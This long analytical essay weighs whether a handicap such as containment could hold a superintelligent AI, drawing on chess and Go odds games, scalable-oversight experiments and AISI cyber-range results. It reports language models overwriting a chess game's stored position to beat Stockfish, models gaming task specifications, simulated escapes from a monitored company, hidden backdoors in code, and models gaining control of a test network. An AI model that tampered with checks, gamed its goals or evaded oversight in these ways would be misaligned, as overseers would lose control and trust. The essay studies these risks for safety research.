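In March 2025, soon after the odds engines began using search-contempt, Kaufman estimated the Lichess blitz ratings that people would need to break even against Leela at five minutes plus three seconds a move. With Leela playing White, the estimates were 3200 at knight odds, 3050 at rook odds and 2550 at queen odds. Only a few people had ratings above 3000. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, was at 3131, which gives him an expected score of about 40% at knight odds under the Elo formula.

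Kaufman thought that, at queen odds, a typical International Master (FIDE rating 2400) would come out slightly ahead of the engine and a typical FIDE Master (2300) slightly behind. That month the International Master Levy Rozman beat the queen-odds engine by only 3 to 2, as Kaufman reported in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*.

By comparison, titotal's 90% score corresponds to a lead of 382 rating points, so if titotal's FIDE strength was about 1100, Stockfish without its queen performed at only about 720. Kaufman estimates that Leela without its queen performed at between 2300 and 2400, about 1,600 points higher, even though Stockfish is the stronger program in ordinary chess. Faster games favour Leela, and ten games are a small sample, but neither is likely to explain more than part of the gap.

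One commenter, rated about 2100 on Lichess at fast speeds, also found Leela without a queen harder to beat than Stockfish without a rook. The player beat Stockfish 16 at rook odds on the first attempt. Against Leela at queen odds, the same player needed more than 50 games to win once with one minute plus one second a move, and was only competitive with three minutes plus two seconds.

The earlier forecast that a grandmaster would reliably beat AlphaZero without its queen had the same problem. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* put AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and a pawn's value at about 200 rating points, so losing the queen would lower AlphaZero's rating to about 1500. A grandmaster rated 2500 would then have an expected score of 99.7% under the Elo formula.

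Nobody has tested this forecast on AlphaZero, and it may well be right about that program. AlphaZero used the ordinary search that did so badly at queen odds in Joshi's experiment, and DeepMind had not trained it to give odds. But the essay used the example to show what superintelligence in general cannot overcome, and the forecast was far too confident about the best possible engine. Kaufman's figures put Leela without its queen some 850 points above the predicted 1500 in blitz. A grandmaster rated 2500 would score about 70% against an engine of that strength.

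At faster speeds the grandmaster may not be the favourite. In July 2025 Jaan Ehlvest, a 63-year-old grandmaster rated 2532 who had once been fifth in the world, played four games against a newly upgraded queen-odds version of Leela, with three minutes for each game. Kaufman reports that Leela won three and lost one. Ehlvest blamed his losses mainly on playing faster than necessary. At classical speed a grandmaster would probably still win easily at queen odds, since Kaufman estimated after the Jerusalem event that an International Master could break even with the smaller handicap of rook odds.

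The forecast went wrong because it took AlphaZero's rating in ordinary chess and subtracted a fixed amount for the queen. That works only if a program's skill on even terms carries over to positions in which it is far behind, and Joshi's results show that it may not. titotal made the same assumption when converting the experiment into Elo ratings, starting from Stockfish's rating of 3549 and calculating how many points each extra piece had added to the human's strength.

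### What a larger handicap can still do

The existence claim still holds within chess despite the odds-trained engines, because the rules alone establish it. A lone king can never give checkmate, so a player with nothing else can't win, however skilled. A human who knows how to checkmate with a king and queen can beat any opponent reduced to a bare king. titotal mentions this case only in passing, but it supports the existence claim more firmly than the games with Stockfish do, because it doesn't depend on any particular program's weaknesses.

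In practice, much smaller handicaps are enough. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess and had lost several times to Leela at queen odds before giving up. With Leela missing both bishops and both knights, the commenter drew one game by stalemate and won on the ninth attempt, after about 40 minutes in all. The commenter thought that superhuman search is much less useful when there is little to search. Once Leela was down to a king and a rook, it had so few possible moves that a beginner could check each one for danger.

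That is a stronger version of titotal's point about exchanging pieces. A large enough handicap leaves the stronger side so few options that the weaker side can examine them all. But the size needed depends on the opponent, and people have misjudged it in both directions. In 2020, most survey respondents wrongly thought that Komodo could overcome a knight handicap against a grandmaster in rapid chess. In March 2025, Kaufman estimated that Leela, playing without its queen, was close to breaking even with ordinary grandmasters in blitz. He recalls that ten years earlier the best engine was about level with them at knight odds, and that people would have taken a suggestion of queen odds as a joke.

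Kaufman concluded that chess was more complicated than people had thought. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* expects that the engines can still improve moderately and suggests one way to do it. Leela's training used a model of human players in general, but an engine could study its next opponent's past games and learn which mistakes that person tends to make.

When Leela beats a grandmaster at knight odds, that is evidence that a knight is too small a handicap against the best possible engine under those conditions, since a better engine would do at least as well. But when titotal beats Stockfish at queen odds, a queen is enough against Stockfish, and another program may still overcome the same handicap. To rely on a handicap, people would need some reason to think they had tested it against an opponent that made the best use of what it had left.

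## The view that chess leaves out what matters

Odds-trained engines use their remaining pieces far better than Stockfish does, but they can still only move those pieces. In a 2025 forum exchange about whether safeguards could hold against a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person), one commenter noted that Stockfish can't change the rules, edit the file that stores the position, or punch its opponent and take their wallet. The commenter would accept a chess engine only as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do.

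Robert Miles, whose comparison of humanity to an amateur facing a grandmaster prompted titotal's experiment, expects a wide gap in ability between humans and AGI. In *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, a 2025 interview by Liron Shapira, he argues that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could build a technological civilisation, because culture changes so much faster than biology that our ancestors would have built one almost as soon as they were able to. He adds that a large number of people is already far more capable than one person, and that a project on that scale would achieve even more if everyone in it had the mind of the mathematician John von Neumann. If AI systems become that capable, including at social problems, and pursue a goal, he thinks they will probably achieve it.

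The argument from evolution is a good reason to think that much better minds than ours are possible, but it doesn't show how much such a mind could do with few resources. The example of a large project doesn't show this either, because a large project has more hands, money and equipment than one person as well as more brains. Miles is less fatalistic than the chess comparison suggests. He told Shapira that the peril is "very escapable" and that what people do now matters more than the technical questions. The comparison describes a fight that has already begun, but people may still be able to avoid one.

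*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also uses chess to argue that the smarter side wins. An amateur can't predict Stockfish's moves but can easily predict that it will win, even though the moves determine the result. The amateur knows all the rules, but nobody can work out everything that follows from them. A surprising move by a stronger player is a sign that it has seen a consequence the amateur missed.

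In ordinary chess, people can predict that an engine will win without predicting its moves, because they have watched engines win from an equal start many times. In titotal's queen-odds games, Stockfish's moves were just as hard to predict, but it usually lost. Predicting the winner requires knowing the starting position and the rules as well as who is smarter.

Yudkowsky's short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (November 2025) is about Mr. Humman, a small-town club player who denies that such gaps in ability exist. He gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master. Tessa, a young woman in the town, points out that he would need a rating of about 2330 to have that chance. Humman loses, then offers to partner with the master so that each can make up for the other's weaknesses. The master replies that Humman could surely teach him many things, but not about chess,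 whose possibilities "are not as wide as the Earth". Later, Humman tells Tessa that nothing could be truly more intelligent than a person, just as nobody could be truly better than he is at chess. While they are still arguing, flying robots the size of mosquitoes kill them both.

Some readers objected that hardly anyone who follows the debate reasons like Humman. The story is a fair reply to people who do, but titotal, who started from a gap of more than 2,400 rating points, isn't one of them. Nobody in the story plays with a handicap, so the story has no bearing on the existence claim. The ending is more relevant, because Humman and Tessa never agreed to a contest with an AI and didn't know that one had started.

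### Who enforces the handicap

When Leela plays without its queen, the rules of chess prevent it from putting the queen back. It can get a new queen only by promoting a pawn at the far end of the board, and the human can see the pawn coming. The human can therefore concentrate on winning rather than on enforcing the handicap.

In containment, the handicap consists of locks, permissions and people, and the AI may be able to act on all of them. It could persuade an operator to give it access, or find a weakness in the software that restricts it, and a more capable AI would be better at both. The operators therefore need to know how much of the handicap will remain when they rely on it, as well as how large it is at the start.

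Suppose that a laboratory has five safeguards and each has a 99% chance of lasting through any given month, independently of the others. If the laboratory needs all five, its chance of getting through a year is

0.99^(5 × 12) = 0.55

If each of the five safeguards has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, and the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail in the same month is 0.01^5, or one in ten billion. Any one of them would be enough, so containment would fail only in that case. Accidents rarely disable every safeguard at once, but an intelligent opponent would look for a way to do it. If one administrator can switch off all five, for example, an AI only has to persuade that administrator.

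Another rule of chess that protects a player with extra pieces is that pieces never change sides. Capturing a rook worth 5 points shifts the balance of material by 5, but a rook that defected would shift it by 10, because one side would lose the rook and the other would gain it. Outside chess, weapons, computers and people can all end up working for the other side. When titotal imagined humans firing a missile at a rogue AI's servers, a reader of the post replied by imagining the AI launching the missile. A list of humanity's resources may therefore overstate its advantage.

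Chess players also take turns, so even if Leela finds its move in a second, it has to wait for its opponent. One commenter on the forum copy of the post pointed out that a much faster AI could make a thousand moves in the real world for each one of ours.

Speed alone may not be decisive. Garry Kasparov (2017) recalls that Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second while a human could manage two or three, "and yet we competed equally." Deep Blue needed that speed to make up for poorer judgement, a weakness an AGI might not have. Kasparov also thinks chess suited the older kind of machine because the game has strict rules and a clear goal, which business, education and investing lack.

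Another commenter expected an outnumbered AGI to make allies and gather resources in secret, as an intelligent person in its place would. The closest a losing chess player can come to this is turning over the board, which counts as a loss.

### Language models that tampered with a chess game

In early 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested what language models would do when they could act outside the rules of chess. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports that Palisade told the models to beat Stockfish with the black pieces. The models entered their moves through a command line, which also let them interfere with the game. Some had Stockfish choose their moves or overwrote the game's files.

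*More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (Schneier, 2025) reports that Palisade ran hundreds of trials with each model. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of them and succeeded in 6%, or about one attempt in six. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. None of the other models tried without a hint from the researchers, though Morris reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried when prompted. In one trial, a model wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly", and then changed the stored position so much in its own favour that its opponent resigned.

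This result supports the critics' main point. Stockfish was much better at chess, but its skill didn't help once its opponent could alter the position. The result doesn't show that open rules favour the more intelligent side, since the weaker chess player benefited here. Only the language models could act outside the game, whereas in containment both the AGI and its operators could do so.

The experiment also measured how often models would cheat when they had the chance, not how often they could defeat people trying to stop them. A separate, well-secured program that accepted only legal moves would have blocked the change to the position. To cheat, the models would then have had to tamper with that program, which is much closer to the problem of containment.

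Later work found that the rate of cheating depends heavily on the instructions. Goodhart Labs ran a similar evaluation in 2026, in which a model played Stockfish without being told who its opponent was. The model had access to a chess engine, but asking it for help counted as cheating. *CheatBench* (2026) describes a replication that changed one sentence of the prompt. The stated aim changed from measuring whether the model could beat the best chess algorithms to measuring its ability against other players. Both models then used the engine far less, and one of them, Fable, stopped using it altogether.

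*CheatBench*'s explanation is that no language model can beat a top engine by its own play, so the original prompt left it unclear what the model was supposed to do. Palisade's task was also to beat a powerful engine, so some of its models may have taken this as permission to win by any means. The 37% is therefore a poor guide to how often the same model would break rules it clearly understood.

A model that switches off a safeguard because it misread its instructions can do as much damage as one that does so in defiance. Better wording reduces the risk of misunderstanding, but it isn't a handicap like a missing queen, because it works only while the model complies. It is also hard to show that the risk is gone, since a model that never cheats in 100 trials could still have a true cheating rate of about 3%.

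The behaviour also occurs outside chess. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight kinds of task, five of which didn't involve programming, on which a model could score highly by doing something the designers hadn't intended. Every model they tested did this at a non-negligible rate in most of the settings, with Grok 4 doing it most often and the Claude models least. Using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, to train models to reason raised the rate substantially. Countermeasures applied when the models were in use lowered the rate but didn't eliminate the behaviour.

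### What open rules offer the defenders

Against perfect players, extra moves can't lower an AI's chance of winning, because it can ignore those moves, and extra moves for the humans can't raise it, because they can do the same. Changing a closed game into an open one gives both sides extra moves, so the AI's chance could rise or fall. Human defenders are not perfect players, and extra moves may lead them to blunder. But the critics need a further argument to show that the AI gains more from the open rules than the humans do.

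Unlike a losing chess player, humans trying to contain an AGI can add defenders partway through or change rules that have stopped working. One commenter on the forum copy of titotal's post worried that human institutions would be easy to bring down, citing Nazi Germany's forgery of British banknotes. Another replied that the government could have issued a more secure note and used tax and bank records to restore people's wealth.

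Operators can also cut the power. A reader of *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* had heard this suggestion from a colleague, and answered that a superintelligence would have planned for it and arranged its own supply. But a chess player with only a king left may foresee checkmate many moves ahead and still be unable to prevent it. The AI would have to obtain the other power supply while still under its handicap. If it had already copied itself to millions of hacked personal computers, as a participant in the 2025 forum exchange imagined, cutting the laboratory's power would be too late.

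In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that humans would have AI on their side too. They distinguish short-term AI from long-term AI. Short-term AI produces work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a computer program or a bridge design. Long-term AI pursues strategies over years that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried them out. In their view, the relevant contest is between long-term AI and humans assisted by short-term AI. They compare it to competition between a firm run entirely by AI and one with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

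Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at engineering and hacking but doubt that it would have a large advantage in long-term strategy. The real world is chaotic, and beyond some point even a much better mind can't predict it more accurately than a simple rule of thumb. A plan that depends on many moves and countermoves is therefore less useful than in chess. As evidence, they cite Swedish army entrance tests, on which chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. This was less than the 1.2 for doctors, even though the executives earned three times as much.

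The Swedish figures suggest that intelligence isn't the main thing that gets people to the top of large firms. They are weak evidence about AGI because they cover only a narrow range of human ability, so they can't show what a far more intelligent executive would achieve.

The argument from chaos is more convincing, but it applies better to running a country than to escaping from a laboratory. An escape might take a few hours and depend mostly on hacking, a field where Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass humans. So their case for containment requires the defenders to have AI of similar ability.

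They suggest using it, among other things, to build many more formally verified systems, which are mathematically proved to meet a specification. This would make some locks more like the rules of chess. If a program provably never grants access without a certain key, no argument or trick will make it do so. But the AI might still get the key from a person, or use an exploit the specification didn't cover.

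The humans also might not be able to trust their AI helpers. A chess player who gets advice from a much stronger program, without knowing whether the advice is meant to help them win or make them lose, can't simply follow it, and may not be good enough to tell a brilliant sacrifice from sabotage. Barak and Edelman write that short-term systems can't, by design, have long-term goals such as taking over the world, but a helper could do harm without such a goal. The models tested by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues took unintended actions just to score well on the task in front of them, and a helper that did the same could produce a defence that passed its tests but didn't work.

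This objection is weaker when the humans can check the finished work. A small, trusted program can check a proof line by line, and if the proof passes, the motives of the AI that wrote it no longer matter. Much defensive work, such as deciding whether an unusual pattern of network traffic is the start of an attack, is harder to check.

Keeping humans in charge may also slow the defence down. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, Tessa explains that the master wouldn't benefit from Humman's advice, because asking Humman a question would take the master longer than answering it. A human who has to approve every countermeasure could similarly hold back a team of AI defenders. The operators could let the AI act without approval, but then they would depend on its reliability as well as its skill. They could approve some measures in advance, such as automatically closing a connection whenever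 a monitor raises an alarm, and review the case afterwards.

### How much extra intelligence is worth

People also disagree about whether extra intelligence is worth more in the real world or in chess. In chess, one wrong move can turn a win into a loss. A commenter on the forum copy of titotal's post noted that real situations are often different, because most good plans have many slight variations that work about as well. If an ordinary plan gets nearly the same result as a brilliant one, extra intelligence adds little.

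The same commenter gave an example: a far more intelligent forecaster would hardly do better than anyone else at predicting the weather a year ahead. Another commenter answered that the smarter forecaster would do much better at predicting it two days ahead. A machine might also avoid having to make the harder prediction, because a chaotic system is sometimes easier to control than to predict. For example, someone who can't predict which rumour will start a bank run may still be able to start one.

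Other readers thought intelligence would matter more outside chess. Extra skill soon stops mattering in tic-tac-toe, and even the best chess engines often draw with each other. The real world offers far more options, and people handle it so poorly that even a small advantage in intelligence might be decisive.

More options allow better plans, but an AI still needs information and the means to carry them out. The first commenter suggested strategy video games as a closer comparison, because programs win those partly by acting faster and more precisely than people. Limiting the number and precision of a program's actions rules out many of its plans. Operators can similarly limit an AI to a few kinds of output, although nobody knows how much that would reduce the value of its extra intelligence.

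### Which inferences need fixed rules

Measuring the size of a handicap depends on fixed rules. A queen is the same handicap in every chess game because the rules fix what a queen can do and keep the missing one off the board, so results from a million games can all be used to measure the same handicap. In containment, the AI might weaken the handicap, or turn part of it against the operators, before they know a contest has begun. Even if someone discovered how many guards or locked doors were equivalent to a queen, the number would describe the operators' advantage only while the guards stayed loyal and the doors stayed locked.

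The existence claim requires some set of limits that skill can't remove, whether or not both sides have agreed to them. The rules of chess make a lone king harmless, and the laws of physics can play the same role outside chess. For example, a computer can't run without power, whether or not the AI on it cooperates.

This restricts which handicaps can support the claim. A password policy or an instruction not to use the internet depends on people and software behaving as intended. Removing a computer's network hardware is a firmer limit, but the operators also lose whatever they wanted the AI to do online, and they still have to read the AI's answers. We can't learn from chess whether any of these firmer handicaps would leave an AGI useful, because a chess engine doesn't have to do anything except play.

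The limit claim doesn't depend on agreed rules either, because there could be a best possible performance within the laws of physics even if neither side obeyed any human rule. The method claim can still hold when the rules change, as long as people notice the changes, just as Kaufman could leave out games that Leela had played before an upgrade. It is harder to defend if the AI behaves well during the trials and waits for a better opportunity, particularly if the operators have only one chance to get the handicap right.

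## The view that the handicap should be measured on real defences

People who expect resources to decide the contest and people who expect intelligence to decide it both argue from chess, so both have to guess how closely chess resembles containment. An alternative is to measure how a weaker overseer, or a particular defence, performs on tasks closer to the real one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) point out that regulators already set numerical standards for other dangerous technologies. The United States, for example, requires nuclear reactors to keep the frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 years of operation, but nobody can yet give a comparable figure for AI oversight.

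### Oversight as a game

Scalable oversight means having weaker, trusted AI systems supervise stronger ones. Engels and colleagues model it as a game between a Guard, which supervises, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the supervision. They had language models play both roles against each other and used the win rates to give each model two Elo ratings for each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini.

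They then looked at how these ratings depend on a model's general ability. Their measure of general ability was the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. If g is a model's general rating, its rating at a particular game is

E(g) = E1, if g is at most g1

E(g) = E1 + α(g - g1), if g is between g1 and g2

E(g) = E2, if g is at least g2

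Below a general rating of g1, the model is too weak to play the game, so a little more ability makes no difference. Between g1 and g2, each extra point of general rating adds α points of skill at the game. Above g2, more ability doesn't help because the model already plays as well as it can. The slope α can differ between the two roles. If it is 2 for Houdinis and 0.5 for Guards, raising both players' general ratings by 100 points shifts the game by 150 points in Houdini's favour.

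Engels and colleagues checked the shape of this curve with a version of Nim in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who says 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose. Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs played each other. As predicted, the ratings were flat among the weakest models, rose with general ability, and levelled off once the models had found this strategy. Some of the weaker models didn't fit the curve well, possibly because votes on Chatbot Arena partly reflect which answers people like.

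### Four games with different results

The researchers then turned to four games that have more in common with real oversight.

In Mafia, one model secretly plays a criminal among five villagers, who try to identify the criminal and vote it out. Both sides played better as their general ability rose, and the villagers, who are the Guards, improved faster.

In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, here the Guard, decides which is right. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not. The researchers had expected the result for debaters because debaters argue against each other.

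Backdoor Code gave a less reassuring result. Houdini hides a harmful change in a computer program, and the Guard has to say whether the program contains one. The game favours Guards at low levels of ability, and even the strongest Houdinis did little better than 50% against the weakest Guards. But Houdinis gained more from extra ability than Guards did, because they produced more altered programs that worked. The working programs written by stronger models were no harder for Guards to detect.

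The last game, Wargames, simulates containment. One model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and another plays the company's monitor. A third model, the narrator, decides what happens in each of five simulated months and whether the AI has escaped by the end. More capable models did better as the monitor but not as the AI trying to escape.

The narrator may be the reason that extra ability didn't appear to help an AI escape. Gemini 2.0 Flash narrated every game, so a plan worked only if that model judged it believable. In 12% of the transcripts, it introduced the same invented scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, who appears to come from a chatbot site. Engels and colleagues suggest another explanation, that stronger and weaker models chose similar strategies. They also acknowledge that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping.

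### Success rates for nested oversight

In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still, and so on. The first model therefore doesn't have to oversee a much stronger one directly. The chain succeeds only if every step succeeds.

Suppose that the target's general rating is 400 points above the trusted model's, but that the two are evenly matched at the oversight game because the game favours Guards. Direct oversight then succeeds half the time. Now add a model halfway between them, and suppose that each point of general rating is worth one point at the game in either role. The trusted model has a 200-point advantage over the intermediate one, which gives it a 76% chance of success. The intermediate model then has the same chance against the target, so the chain succeeds with probability

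0.76 × 0.76 = 0.58

The extra step raises the chance of success from 50% to 58%. The chance falls to 56% with three steps and 52% with four, because each step is also another opportunity to fail.

Engels and colleagues did this calculation for their four games, using the slopes they had measured and the best number of steps for each game. The table shows their estimates for a 400-point gap in general rating.

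| Game | Side that gains more from extra ability | Chance that nested oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest success rate, but it is weak evidence that the judge contributes anything at that gap, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. A player choosing at random would almost never win the other games, so the 13.5% for Mafia may reflect more actual skill at oversight.

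All four figures are also extrapolations. The models in the study had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, so no two were as much as 400 points apart. The calculation assumes that the measured lines continue beyond that range without levelling off, although levelling off was predicted and confirmed in Nim. If Houdini's skill levelled off first, the true success rates could be higher, and if the Guard's did, they could be lower. The models were only following instructions to deceive, and one that had learned to deceive over long training might be better at it.

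Even if the four figures were exact, nobody could combine them into one figure for oversight in general. Their average is about 21%, but that would be the overall success rate only if the AI faced each task equally often. An AI that could choose its task would choose the one where oversight is weakest. If it could attempt all four and needed to succeed only once, and if the results were independent, the overseers' chance of stopping it every time would be

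0.517 × 0.135 × 0.100 × 0.094 = 0.0007

or less than one in a thousand.

The same gap in general ability also calls for a large handicap in Wargames and hardly any in Debate. If each success rate were the score in a single game, the Elo formula would put the Guard about 390 points short of break-even in Wargames and slightly past it in Debate. If both sides' models improve at the same rate, the handicap needed grows over time in Backdoor Code, where Houdini gains ground, and shrinks in the other three games. Since the results differ this much across four fairly simple oversight games, a chess result can't be expected to predict any of them.

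A success rate for oversight also means little unless we know how often the oversight is repeated. Engels and colleagues consider a laboratory that repeats nested oversight at regular intervals and would lose control permanently if the oversight ever failed. If it is repeated monthly and succeeds 99% of the time, the laboratory's chance of still being in control falls to one half after 69 months.

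### How testers rate a safe

Testers of burglary-resistant safes have long measured containment in time. They class a safe by how many minutes it withstands skilled attackers with a specified set of tools. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), also called UL 687, defines the American classes. In a class name, TL means the safe resists tools, TR adds torches, and TX adds torches and explosives. The number gives the minutes, and X6 means the testers may attack all six sides.

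| Class | What the testers may use | Where they may attack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL-15, TL-30 | Tools | Door and front | 15 or 30 |
| TRTL-30 | Tools and torches | Door and front | 30 |
| TL-15X6, TL-30X6 | Tools | All sides | 15 or 30 |
| TRTL-15X6, TRTL-30X6, TRTL-60X6 | Tools and torches | All sides | 15, 30 or 60 |
| TXTL-60X6 | Tools, torches and explosives | All sides | 60 |

For a TL-30 rating, two testers get 30 minutes of net working time, according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*. The retailer Dean Safe explains that the clock runs only while a tool is working on the safe, not while the testers replace a broken drill bit, so a real attack would take much longer than the rating suggests. According to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*, the testers succeed if they open the door or make a six-square-inch hole through the door or the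 front. Another retailer, Safe and Vault Store, adds that safes in the TL-15 class all face the same tools and usually the same group of engineers. This makes the ratings comparable, much as two chess results are easier to compare if the engine hasn't changed between matches.

An owner can use the rating to judge roughly how long help can take to arrive. A TL-30 safe may be enough for a shop whose alarm brings the police within ten minutes, but not for a house that stands empty all summer. How well the safe protects its contents therefore also depends on the rest of the defence, which the testers don't measure.

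A TL-30 rating also doesn't measure resistance to torches. A safe in that class might resist a torch for an hour or for two minutes, and the owner can't tell which from the label. The same goes for an attack through the back, since the TL-30 test covers only the door and front. When someone invents a new cutting tool, the old rating is still a correct record of the test, but it becomes a worse guide to how the safe will hold up in a burglary. Somebody has to attack the safe with the new tool to find out how much worse.

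Safe owners can accept this because burglars' tools and skills change fairly slowly, and because they can insure what they might lose. The *Guide to Physical Security* (1980), a manual on safes and vaults, covers both the classes and the insurance factors to consider when choosing a safe. An insurer can pay for a burglary and adjust its premiums afterwards. The skill of an AI that people needed to contain might change much faster, and compensation for the harm it did might be impossible.

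### The Zero Energy network

The nearest equivalent of a safe test for AI is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that testers ask a model to break into. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds such ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports the results on the hardest.

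Zero Energy is a cyber range that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its builders followed many recommended security practices and did not plant a way in, as had been done in earlier ranges. AI models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 that finished. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

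Constantin gives medians of $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for its predecessor's. A safe has to hold for its whole rated time, so the fastest run is the fairest comparison with a safe's rating. That run took GPT-6.2 Astra 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. By that measure, Zero Energy could be rated for five hours at most against this model.

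The test conditions affect what this figure means for containment, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the main ones.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which normally make them refuse this kind of work. The results therefore don't show what a member of the public could do with the same models. But this was the right choice for studying containment, because an AI working against its operators could not be relied on to refuse.

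The network had automated protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems were watching for attacks and responding to them. This makes the result much less informative about a defended network. A security team that noticed the attack would have had plenty of time to disconnect a machine within five hours. The models also had no reason to hide their activity, and hiding it might have slowed them down or made them fail. AISI acknowledges that its ranges lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to such tests, partly because models may soon beat every range without them.

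The models also started from a better position than AISI had intended, because someone had set up part of the network wrongly. It was as if the organisers had meant to remove the models' queen but had removed a less valuable piece, a mistake that a chess player would notice at once. The test therefore can't show whether the models would have beaten the network as designed. But operators of real networks make mistakes of this kind too, and the strength of a containment system depends on what its operators actually build.

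AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, which both helped the models. But Zero Energy was also small and tidy, with no real users to make mistakes and no forgotten old systems, which made the models' task harder. AISI noted that larger budgets or better supporting software could have improved the models' results.

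Zero Energy also tests breaking into a network, while containment means stopping an AI from getting out of one. Breaking in and getting out both involve turning limited access into wider access, so the result is some evidence about containment, and much closer evidence than a chess game. But an operator could give a contained AI far less to work with than the models had in this test.

### How long a measurement lasts

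Zero Energy stopped GPT-5.6 Sol every time in AISI's tests, but the two Astra models beat it the first time AISI tested them. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". The people who had just spent five months designing, building and securing the range were best placed to judge its strength, and they still overestimated how long it would last.

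The results also show only roughly how strong an attacker the network could withstand. The network stopped one model every time and never stopped the next two. The Elo formula can't convert scores of 0% and 100% into a rating difference, so the break-even attacker could be anywhere between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. AISI would need a model of intermediate strength, or a series of networks each slightly harder than the last, to locate it. The times and costs are more informative because they still distinguish between two models that both succeed every time.

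The same improvement looks much smaller on a different set of tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) in a suite called FrontierCyber, compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas on Zero Energy success rose from no runs to every completed run. The results differ because Zero Energy was a single, long task whose difficulty happened to lie between the abilities of the two models, while FrontierCyber contains many tasks of varying difficulty. A laboratory could not tell from either result how much to strengthen its own containment.

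Cheaper models can also make a measurement out of date. The Decoder reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, match the cyber performance of the best closed models from about four months earlier, though on The Last Ones they are about seven months behind. A test of the same length on AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one attempt with Opus costs as much as about 70 with DeepSeek. If a weak attacker has a 1% chance of success per attempt and the attempts are independent, 70 attempts give it about an even chance of succeeding at least once. A rating for a defence against AI therefore has to specify both the attacker and the number of attempts it gets.

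A laboratory containing its own newest model has less time still, because each new model is an untested attacker. It could use the new model to attack its own containment before giving the model more access. This test would be a better guide than any result from chess or an older model. A successful attack would prove that the defence was too weak, but a failed one would show only that this model had not got out with the tools and time it had. The laboratory would also have to consider whether the test resembled the situation it was worried about.

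Standards for safes also go out of date, but they take years to do so. ULSE replaced its 2005 edition in 2011, and the British version of the European standard, BSI's *Secure storage units* (2012), lasted until 2019. Zero Energy took five months to build, and AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on it ran for four days.

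## Moves that cannot be listed and exploits nobody has found

AISI's tests show whether particular models got into a network in the time they had, but they can't show how many other ways in there are. In a board game, a simple program can list every legal move, but a player who has the full list may still not know which moves win. A Go player has at most 362 legal moves, including passing, yet the board allows about 10^172 positions, far too many to check. For years, the strongest Go programs could be beaten in a way that an amateur could easily have prevented.

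### How a weak program beat KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023; first posted in 2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest downloadable Go program. KataGo learns by playing against itself and uses the same kind of search as AlphaZero. The researchers trained a second program, the attacker, on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker's search used KataGo's own network to predict replies, so it planned for one opponent's habits, much as odds-trained engines plan for human mistakes. The attacker could query the network for its move in any position but could not see the network's internal values.

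An untrained program loses every game to KataGo, so it has little to learn from. The researchers therefore started the attacker against an early, weak version of KataGo and switched to a stronger version whenever the attacker was winning often enough. Later they also let KataGo search further ahead.

The first attacker exploited the way KataGo passes. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker reached positions in which KataGo estimated that it was far ahead and passed, although it was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training the attacker took only 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo had. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

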